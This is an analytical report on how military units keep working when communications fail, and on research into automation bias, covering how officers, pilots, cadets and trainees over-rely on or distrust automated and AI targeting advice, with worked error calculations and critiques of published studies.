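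When the link returns, the unit and headquarters exchange only the records that changed. Suppose a company has been out of contact for six hours and has 300 changes of one kilobyte each. Sending them at 20 kilobits per second takes two minutes. If brigade has 5,000 changes for the company, those take another 33 minutes, so friendly positions and new no-fire zones should go first and old supply reports last. The software also has to discard orders that expired in the queue. Otherwise, a fire order from before the break could appear on the crew's tablet as if it were new, even though friendly infantry are now at the target. If two people have changed the same target's record, someone should compare the times and sources of their observations.

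### The Pacific pilot

Distances in the Pacific make it more urgent that forward units can work without headquarters. Bala Selvam, a former Marine, became chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific in early 2025 and found workflows designed for places with excellent networks. The regional command's headquarters in Hawaii was 9,000 miles from its second-largest data centre, which Selvam considered too far to transfer data efficiently, according to Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI*.

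A signal in optical fibre covers that distance and returns in about 0.15 seconds, a delay that hardly matters to a gun crew. The stronger reasons for moving computers forward are that long routes have limited capacity and an enemy can cut them. Selvam and Amazon's cloud division planned small computing clusters for battalions to replace large ones that served whole divisions. The small clusters would need less power and, the planners hope, be harder to target. Commanders would also state which tasks people do and which AI agents do, for example giving people six tasks out of ten and agents the other four.

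The design assumed that units would stay connected until a conflict began, and most of the analysis ran in the cloud. Joshua Hobgood of Amazon said the team later realised that smaller models could deliver results in the field. Neither Hobgood nor Selvam gave figures for accuracy, battery life or how long units could work offline. The pilot is a sensible plan for working without a connection, but there is no published evidence yet that it succeeds.

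### Mission command

A crew whose tablet works without a connection still needs permission to fire. The organisational remedy is mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates the purpose and limits of a task and let them choose how to do it, so that they can act without contact.

Suppose brigade orders a gun crew to fire at an enemy vehicle's map position at 14:00. If the vehicle leaves at 13:50 and the link is down, the order is useless. A better order would tell the crew to keep enemy vehicles off the bridge until dark because the battalion will withdraw across it. It would also limit the crew to 40 shells and forbid firing into the village. The crew could then choose new targets itself, and would know it could stop once the battalion was across.

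The order also has to specify who may approve a strike when brigade can't. For example, brigade might let the company commander approve fire at vehicles on one stretch of road until midnight. The commander would have to decide without brigade's satellite images, target database or legal advice. It therefore makes sense to delegate more authority over an open field than over a town, where a mistake is more likely to kill civilians.

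Reports of friendly positions also go out of date while communications are down. Armies deal with this by agreeing on boundaries in advance, such as a river that no friendly unit will cross before morning. Unlike a position report, an agreed line stays valid without updates, provided everyone keeps to it.

Delegation has other drawbacks. Two isolated companies may fire at the same vehicle while neither watches the road behind it, and a division can't easily concentrate its artillery on one threat if it doesn't know which units have shells left. To act on their own, subordinates need training and their commander's trust. The network may weaken both, because a general who can watch every fire mission on a screen can also interfere in it. Turner said that Ukraine had trouble moving senior leaders away from Soviet habits of centralised command, and that some American leaders still think as they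 did in the 2010s, when no enemy seriously contested their use of radio.

In *Military must train to fight when communications break down*, Losey (2023) reports that Matt Farmer, a US Army doctrine analyst, argued for a decentralised approach to some operations because communications will not always work. In *Talking to Ourselves*, the commander of a company of about 130 soldiers describes how people used voice radio, hand-drawn grids on paper maps, and photos of screens when the networks couldn't move information fast enough. These methods kept information moving, but copying coordinates by hand risks mistakes. The results published so far from the 2026 trials don't compare units that had more authority to decide with units that had less, so the case for giving units that authority, known as mission command, still rests mainly on reasoning and military experience.

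### Turning the network off on purpose

Soldiers need to practise all this before a real outage. Exercise planners often just tell a unit that it has lost communications. At Ivy Mass, they disrupted the equipment itself, using eleven cyber teams and a dozen high-powered jammers. They simulated only the GPS jamming, because of domestic restrictions. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes a small box that technicians connect in line with a vehicle's communications equipment. It imitates the loss of satellite or mobile connections without transmitting, so it doesn't disturb civilians nearby. It can also repeat the same outage, which would let the Army compare how different units cope.

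The soldiers learned that destroying the nearest jammer doesn't end the jamming, because others further away continue at lower strength. Brig. Gen. Michael Kaloostian, who directed the attacks, wants units to train this way at their home bases with small, cheap jammers, instead of waiting for a turn at a national training centre.

Selvam tried a cruder method on headquarters staff in the Pacific, taking away their computers, putting up whiteboards listing their tasks, and making them walk to the operations centre to deliver their work. Staff got software back only when they could say what they needed it for. Selvam had expected senior leaders to list hundreds of essential tasks, but they named about ten. The aim was to find out which tools people needed, but the exercise also made staff practise working without them.

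### What the 2026 trials showed

The clearest case of a unit working while disconnected comes from Ivy Sting 5, early in the year. The Army removed a unit's satellite and commercial links and cut its connection to higher headquarters. The division still completed an electronic warfare targeting and firing sequence over the local mesh, according to Anduril's account in ASDNews. This shows that the local network can support a complete mission, but Anduril doesn't say how many attempts failed or how long the unit was disconnected. This is probably the same episode as the cavalry squadron's outage and reconnection, so the two accounts shouldn't count as separate successes.

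James Maxwell, who led a team running the outages in the Ivy Mass exercise, said that reports of soldiers overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. The increase is difficult to interpret because the planners also caused far more interference than usual, and nobody can work out a success rate without the number of failures.

*Accelerating Transformation* (Marino, 2026) reports that the division was due to fight July's Project Convergence with NGC2 as its only command system. The Army kept suppliers' staff out of the training area, which made the exercise a fairer test of whether soldiers could manage alone. Axios reported that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use the tablets. More than 100 assessors collected data. However, the Army was still developing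 its simulation of complex network failures, according to *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026). After the exercise, the Army's test command said it was still working on the results and had nothing to share.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026) describes a "self-healing" mesh network in the Corps' March exercise and reports that sharing rocket flight paths digitally cut the time needed to clear airspace by up to 80 per cent. That figure measures the benefit of a working network. Defense One found it hard to learn whether the Marines' tests had ever cut off access to the cloud.

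### Weight, training and emissions

Units must carry, learn to use and hide every backup they bring. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* describes scouts in the Mojave who tried to take a drone's case and eleven batteries up to an observation post on their first day. "Everyone was drained," one of them said, and the team settled on two batteries. A spare radio and its batteries would have to fit in the same space. The Army plans to use as many as 23 kinds of hardware in NGC2, and 1st Lt. R. Forrest Ansell Jr., who advised Ukraine's forces with Turner, said that many signal soldiers arrive trained on systems the Army dropped long ago. Ansell also warned that an enemy can detect an antenna, a cable or the heat of a generator and target it within minutes. Soldiers could need half an hour to take down even the new command posts.

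Supporters of backups can answer much of this. A vehicle can carry the spare terminal, and a radio emits nothing while it is off. Brasher's force moved its busiest transmitters furthest from the enemy and spread out until it felt "uncomfortably dispersed". Ukrainian units buy thermal covers to hide the heat of their Starlink terminals. Some remedies add no weight. Ellis, the 4th's commander, who said "we're not going to tech our way out of this problem", recommends moving to higher ground when interference starts.

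Keeping a backup radio switched off hides it from the enemy, but a crew that never practises with it may not discover a flat battery or an expired encryption key until the main link fails.

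## How automation bias works

Backup links can carry the label "launcher" to the gun crew, but it is mainly up to the officer at brigade who approves the strike to notice if the label is wrong. Psychologists have studied people in this position since the early 1990s, at first in aircraft cockpits. They found that people often miss mistakes they could easily have spotted on their own, because a machine has already given them an answer.

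### How checking declines

Suppose the officer has forty detections waiting, two radio nets to listen to and a commander who wants an update. To check one label properly, the officer has to open the drone video, compare it with earlier reports and perhaps call the drone team. At three minutes each, forty checks would take two hours.

Accepting an automated label is tempting because it takes a second and the label is usually right. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who tested pilots of computerised aircraft in the 1990s, defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental rule of thumb.

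The officer may begin by opening every video, then open only the doubtful ones, and later only those near houses. Most labels are correct, so most approvals cause no harm, and each one makes the next feel safer. This trust rests on weak evidence, because an officer who stops checking also stops finding mistakes. If the software labels a tractor as a launcher and the crew shells it and reports a launcher destroyed, the software seems more accurate than it is.

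Drivers get comfortable with automation in the same way. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who had tested the company's driver-assistance system while reading emails and taking calls: "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". Seeing a system fail can have the opposite effect and make people reluctant to use it, which is known as algorithm aversion.

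Errors of omission can happen when the system sends no message and the officer takes that as evidence that the woods are empty. They are harder to find afterwards than errors of commission, because there is a record of an approved strike but not of a launcher that nobody noticed.

### The cockpit experiments

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised some of the pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't burning, and 75 per cent of that group did so even though cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

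*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. Skitka's report to NASA, in *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

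Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and only one student followed none.

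Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the difference as a cause for alarm about cockpit design. The published abstract states that the unaided students outperformed the aided students, which is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided students gave 88.67 correct responses and the unaided students 83.68. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12.

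Each failure therefore did about four times as much harm as a correct prompt did good. If those rates held, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five. This assumes that all mistakes matter equally, which is reasonable for simulated gauges but not for artillery, where one shell on an occupied house can outweigh finding many launchers a little sooner.

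Skitka also describes a follow-up with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Training that explained both kinds of error led them to follow fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Adding a second person to help watch the instruments made no significant difference to either kind of error, though the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve. A second signature on a strike order may therefore add less protection than it appears to.

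Professional pilots made these errors too, not just students working for course credit, who had little at stake. In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omissions than less experienced ones. Pilots who described their decisions afterwards also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An officer who sincerely recalls seeing a launch tube in the video may be similarly mistaken, so investigators need a record of what was on the screen.

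### Too little attention or too much trust?

Skitka and Mosier explain automation bias mainly as a way of saving effort. In a 2010 review that many later researchers rely on, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put more weight on misplaced trust and on how people divide their attention between tasks. They found the bias in beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams. They concluded that simple practice doesn't remove complacency, a related habit of watching a machine too little.

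The 1999 experiment provides evidence for both explanations. The aided students guessed that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. They relied on it heavily anyway, which suggests that distrust alone doesn't make people check. But students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the same researchers later found only a weak link between following wrong instructions and believing that computers make better decisions.

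A commander who wants officers to check the software's output more carefully can tell them how often it is wrong, which should help if they trust it too much. If the problem is limited attention, they also need more time or fewer targets to review.

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and concluded that the bias occurs even when people have only one task. Many researchers had thought it appeared only when people had several tasks at once. The single tasks were mostly diagnostic ones in which the machine's answer was hard to verify, such as reading a medical scan. An image analyst with nothing else to do could therefore still accept a wrong label on a blurred vehicle. The evidence is uneven, because few of the studies reported whether errors were significantly more common with the machine than without it.

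### Why a better machine can let more errors through

In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the engine. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four fifths. Participants who had only the engine to watch caught nearly all the failures. People probably remembered that the system could fail when its reliability varied, but turned to their other tasks when it stayed constant.

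Some reduction in checking is sensible when a system is more accurate, because each error takes longer to find. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and each check takes three minutes, an officer finds one error per hour of checking, on average. At 1 per cent, finding one takes five hours. The officer may be right to spend those hours elsewhere if the mistakes are harmless, but five hours is worth spending to catch a mistake that could kill a family. An officer who has stopped checking in that case is relying on the machine more than its accuracy warrants.

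A simple formula shows how accuracy, volume and checking combine:

errors passed = recommendations × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a headquarters receives 200 recommendations a day, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and its staff catches 80 per cent of the errors. The staff misses 200 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 2 errors a day. A more accurate system then produces 2,000 recommendations a day with an error rate of 1 per cent, but the staff catches only 40 per cent of the errors and misses 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 12. These numbers are invented, but 40 per cent isn't especially pessimistic, since the students in the 1999 experiment resisted only about 35 per cent of the wrong instructions.

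| Situation | Recommendations | Wrong | Share caught | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 200 | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Better system, checking as good as before | 2,000 | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Better system, less checking | 2,000 | 20 | 40% | 12 |

Even if the staff checked as well as before, the number of missed errors would double, because the volume rises tenfold while the error rate falls only to a fifth of its earlier level. Weaker checking then triples that number. To get back to two missed errors a day, the staff would have to catch 90 per cent of errors. In a ten-hour shift, one officer would have three minutes for each of the original 200 recommendations but only 18 seconds for each of the 2,000.

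The new system may still be better, since errors get through in 0.6 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 1 per cent before. It is an improvement if the staff would otherwise have assessed all 2,000 sites by hand and made more mistakes. But if the headquarters uses it to strike ten times as many targets, six times as many errors reach the guns.

The formula covers only errors of commission. To account for omissions, the staff would need to know how many real targets the software overlooked and how many of those somebody else found. The formula also leaves out correct recommendations that an officer wrongly rejects. The share of errors caught is the hardest number to obtain, because a headquarters doesn't know about the errors it missed.

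### Similar mistakes with other causes

An officer who approves fire on a tractor may have made an error that looks like automation bias but has another cause. Different causes need different remedies, so Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance". They argue that it lumps together several mechanisms, and that training, the usual response, addresses only some of them.

Complacency overlaps with automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a weak form of automation bias, which they consider close to complacency, in which a person follows the machine without looking at contrary evidence within easy reach. In the strong form, the person knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway. In the example, a person showing the weak form would never open the video, while a person showing the strong form would watch it, see something like a tractor and decide that the software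 must be right. Making the video easier to open should help with the weak form but may do nothing for the strong form.

Loss of skill is a lasting change in what a person can do alone. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. An officer with automation bias can still recognise a tractor in unlabelled video, but one who has lost the skill cannot, and would also struggle when the link fails and the labels stop arriving.

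Sometimes a person follows the machine because the rules require it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the US Army's procedures for its Patriot air-defence system favoured the machine's judgment, while the Navy's procedures for Aegis, also an automated air-defence system, favoured the human's. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that operators had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision to fire in Patriot's automatic mode. An operator who lets the system fire may be following procedure, and making that operator more sceptical won't help much unless the Army also changes the procedure.

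An impossible workload can also cause errors, separately from automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that analysts using Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, spent only seconds on each name. They argue that if the analysts had no time to check, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system, not from automation bias. Other researchers doubt those reports, but the principle is sound, because calling such errors a bias would blame the analysts for a pace that their commanders set.

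### Evidence from current AI tools

Most of the early experiments on automation bias used simple alarms and checklists. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the bias persists with newer AI, and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has grown since early 2025. They add that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Their examples come mainly from medicine, writing and data labelling.

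In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to review what were presented as AI suggestions for carbon dioxide figures taken from tables in company reports. One group only had to flag errors, while a second also had to supply the corrections. The second group corrected less and accepted more wrong suggestions. An interface that requires a written reason to reject a target but only one click to approve it could have the same effect on officers.

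Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate overall. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or any other demographic factor, which supports the trust explanation. But Beck and colleagues could not assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as being more careful. Paying participants for good performance had no consistent effect.

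Professional knowledge doesn't eliminate automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed significant automation bias when an advanced language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of clinicians who worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI they felt more confident and less burdened, even in cases where it led them from a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A commander can't judge how well officers have checked a target by asking how confident they are.

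Correct advice also brings large benefits. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that medical students missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong, but made far fewer errors when the alerts were correct. Newer models are probably right more often than the systems in many of these studies, which lowers the error rate in the formula. The 1993 result suggests that people may also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

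### Pressures in a command post

Clinical research links stronger automation bias to time pressure, ambiguous or rare cases, and screens that make acceptance the default, according to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*. A brigade staff searching for a few launchers among thousands of vehicles may face all three conditions at once. Parasuraman and Manzey also found more bias when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. An officer may therefore be less likely to question the recommendation "fire gun 3 at this launcher" than a list of three reports about the same vehicle.

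A heavier workload leaves less time for each check. In a simulation that Cummings and colleagues describe, people supervising Tomahawk missiles performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether events came quickly or slowly. This shows that supervisors have limits, but not how often they accept wrong advice. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed the number of automation-bias errors. A lighter workload would probably help a command post, but the evidence doesn't guarantee it.

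Information is harder to check when its sources are hidden. The brigade officer can open the drone video, but the gun crew may have only the red symbol. If the crew can't get any contrary evidence, firing at the tractor isn't automation bias on its part. Whoever designed the message made the crew depend on other people's checks.

Rank probably adds to the pressure, though none of the experiments described here tested this. A colonel's staff may have approved a target before it reaches a lieutenant, so a lieutenant who questions the label is also questioning the colonel. The lieutenant may also assume that the staff has checked the video, while the staff assumes that people closer to the target will notice anything wrong.

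Accountability can push people to check automated output, but telling them they are accountable may not be enough. When Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who themselves felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced errors by holding students accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. It therefore matters what people are accountable for, since an officer whose commander counts targets per hour has a reason to check less.

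Making the label easy to check is more promising, since Lyell and Coiera link the bias to the mental effort a decision demands. Showing a cropped, time-stamped picture beside the label would let the officer check one against the other in a few seconds.

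## What experiments with soldiers and civilians have found

Most research on automation bias has used pilots, doctors or students. Only a few experiments have asked people to make military decisions, such as identifying an aircraft or approving a strike. American cadets sometimes followed an algorithm's wrong advice, though less often than civilians did. Israeli military personnel trusted an algorithm less than they trusted a human intelligence officer. The researchers measured different things, so both results can be true even though they seem to conflict.

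### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

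After most answers, participants received advice that they believed came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent for people with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The people most inclined to follow the algorithm had close to the average score for knowledge and experience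 of AI.

These figures measure reliance, not over-reliance, because they also count people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Horowitz and Kahn report better evidence that knowledge helps. Among participants who had done badly in practice, they compared changes that corrected a mistake with changes that introduced one. Corrections made up about half of these changes for people with the least AI background and nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly, and people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many other ways.

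Less skilled participants were also more likely to change their answers on AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. The rate rose by about 3.5 percentage points in harder rounds and by 1.7 points when the algorithm was described as well tested.

The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, so even the algorithm described as "extensively" tested was right only about half the time. Participants had at most ten rounds to notice this. It was reasonable for them to believe the description, so some of their errors reflect misleading information more than poor judgment.

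### West Point cadets and matched civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, offering a little course credit for taking part. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main results cover the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The paper also gives predicted rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. These are higher mainly because the totals used for the first pair seem to include trials in which the AI was right.

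The trial counts support this explanation. Each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easy trials with AI advice, and the 702 civilians about 1,560. The published totals are close to these numbers. If the advice was wrong in half of the trials, the rates roughly double.

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
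|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated trials with wrong advice (half) | 258 | 796 |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Predicted rate when advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The small remaining difference comes from the statistical model, which adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and background in and attitudes toward AI. The higher pair is more useful to a commander because it estimates how often a person accepts a wrong label when one appears.

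Even the higher pair of figures understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI agreed with them. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easy rounds were equally accurate, wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 199 cadet trials and 414 civilian trials. Cadets gave up the right answer in about 10 per cent of those trials, and civilians in about 35 per cent. These estimates are rough because the timed rounds may have been harder than the practice rounds.

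The practice scores suggest another reason for the gap. With only two possible answers, a score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with an answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets were also mostly male and answered three years later than the civilians, who came from nine countries.

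Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. According to Defense One (2026), one hypothesis was that the pressures of battle would make military members more likely to trust faulty output. A 12-minute survey with a countdown cannot rule that out.

Neither cadets nor civilians changed their answers much more often for an algorithm than for a human analyst. Cadets changed theirs in 6.5 per cent of trials with AI and 6.1 per cent with a human. They responded more to what they were told about testing, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Among civilians, this description made almost no difference. The paper's summary statistics show overall rates about twice as high, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact percentages.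 The similar results for AI and human advisers suggest that some of what looks like automation bias in this task is ordinary deference to any adviser.

### The 45 per cent "algorithm aversion" figure

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of cadet trials and 45.1 per cent of civilian trials, and conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. The figures probably don't support this conclusion, because the researchers counted participants as following advice only if they changed an answer to match it. Someone who correctly answered "friendly", and was then correctly told "friendly", had nothing to change and could have been counted as rejecting the advice. The paper's supplement includes an example screen where the advice matches the first answer.

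The counts suggest the same problem. The paper lists 229 cases of aversion among cadets, but the AI gave correct advice in only about 258 of their trials. For civilians, it lists 718 cases, with correct advice in about 796 trials. If all these cases were real rejections, both groups refused correct advice about nine times out of ten, and nearly all their first answers were wrong.

Based again on the practice scores, about 199 of the cadets' 258 trials with correct advice needed no change, which leaves about 59 in which a cadet could have rejected the advice. The corresponding number for civilians would be about 382. The similar published rates may therefore hide a large difference between the groups. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. They could settle this by counting only trials in which the first answer was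 wrong and the AI was right.

### A replica targeting system in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers, Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, built a close replica of an AI decision-support system that the military uses for targeting. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limits and unclear accountability.

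In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from an AI system. The gap was greatest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, and giving participants more detailed information eliminated it. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

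The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the effect, which could be small even if the evidence for it is strong. If one experiment divided 1,000 people equally between the two sources, and about half of them approved the strike, a difference of about six percentage points would be statistically significant, but a commander would worry much more about a difference of 40 points.

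People may trust AI less than a human officer and still approve most of the strikes it recommends. Suppose participants approved 85 per cent of strikes based on human intelligence and 80 per cent of those based on AI. The comparison would show which source they prefer, but not whether they would notice if the AI had mistaken a tractor for a launcher.

It is also hard to say whether the distrust was a mistake, as the term "algorithm aversion" implies. Participants may have had good reason to think that an experienced intelligence officer knows things the software doesn't. A reader of the Schneier blog suggested that they may also have been more careful than usual because researchers were studying them. Reports about Lavender had made AI targeting controversial before the paper appeared.

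The study's main strength is that its participants were military personnel judging strikes on a realistic screen. This is much closer to the brigade officer's job than identifying aircraft in an online survey.

### Australian trainees and labels on video

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. The Australian Army funded the work. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. They watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. They aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot, but their orders allowed them to shoot only after "positive identification" of hostile intent.

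Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-detection software, and others had none. Some of the labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to how often trainees made the right decision. The researchers suggest that trainees relied on their own eyes, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong.

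Trainees sometimes misjudged what they saw. In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera, and trainees made far more mistakes when it was a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that trainees were right about 93 per cent of the time with the rifle and 29 per cent with the camera, even in the sharper video. Many trainees therefore seem to have shot someone holding a camera. There is no clear sign that correct labels helped them. Trainees may have distrusted the labels, or may not have read them while keeping a crosshair on the person.

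The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. In the sharper cabin clips, correct labels had an estimated effect of zero, but the margin of error runs from cutting the odds of a right decision by a third to raising them by half. The result also applies only to people who can see the object directly, and the gun crew can't.

### What senior US officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the military will choose its future generals and admirals from this group. They read about the US Army adopting a new AI technology in a large war against an enemy of similar strength. Each officer rated nine versions of the scenario, which differed on nine factors, including the technology's purpose and precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians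 died.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.59 for the least precise AI and 0.70 for the most precise, a difference of less than half a point on the survey's original five-point scale. Even 0.59 is slightly above neutral, so the officers don't appear to reject AI outright. They trusted it more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when it followed international rules or left people some control.

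Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The survey shows that officers distinguish between uses of AI, but they only answered questions about a hypothetical system and didn't have to accept or reject a recommendation. An officer who prefers precise AI may still approve a wrong label from a system with a reputation for precision.

Earlier research also found distrust of drones when lives were at risk. In a 2019 study by Macdonald and Schneider, cited by Lushenko, soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. The participants included soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground, and people who fly drones may trust them more.

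*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on how the US public views battlefield AI, including how much people blame a drone operator when a mistake kills civilians. Fear of such blame could make operators more careful, but the experiments did not test operators' decisions.

### Why many scholars still expect rubber-stamping

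Many scholars of law and ethics worry that people will approve whatever the machine suggests. Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that turning complex judgments into scores and thresholds can steer commanders towards the machine's choices. Some of the concern comes from Gaza. In testimony recounted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), intelligence sources told newspapers that people acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, though other accounts differ.

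Shereshevsky objects that scholars have repeated this prediction so often that it may become accepted without evidence. They also tend to overlook research showing that people often hesitate to rely on machines when the stakes are high. The objection is fair, because none of these experiments shows military personnel approving nearly everything a machine recommends, and the Israeli result is direct evidence against the idea that they automatically prefer a machine to a person.

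But the scholars' argument is largely about conditions the experiments left out. An officer who rejects a doubtful target in a quiet room might approve it in a command post with forty other targets waiting. Scepticism would also make little difference if procedures favoured the machine's output, as they did with Patriot.

More distrust doesn't necessarily mean fewer strikes either. Shereshevsky imagines people finding 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finding 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90 per cent of the targets found by people, they would order 90 strikes. If distrust cut approval of the AI's targets to 45 per cent, they would still order more than 8,000. Shereshevsky considers this growth in lawful destruction a more serious risk than automation bias. The argument is theoretical, however, and an army may not have the weapons to strike so many targets.

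### How both readings could be right

The studies disagree partly because researchers defined bias differently. Researchers in Israel looked for people trusting a machine more than a person, while those at West Point looked for people accepting a machine's wrong answer. An officer could trust a person more than a machine and still accept some of the machine's mistakes, so researchers can find no automation bias in one study and some in the other.

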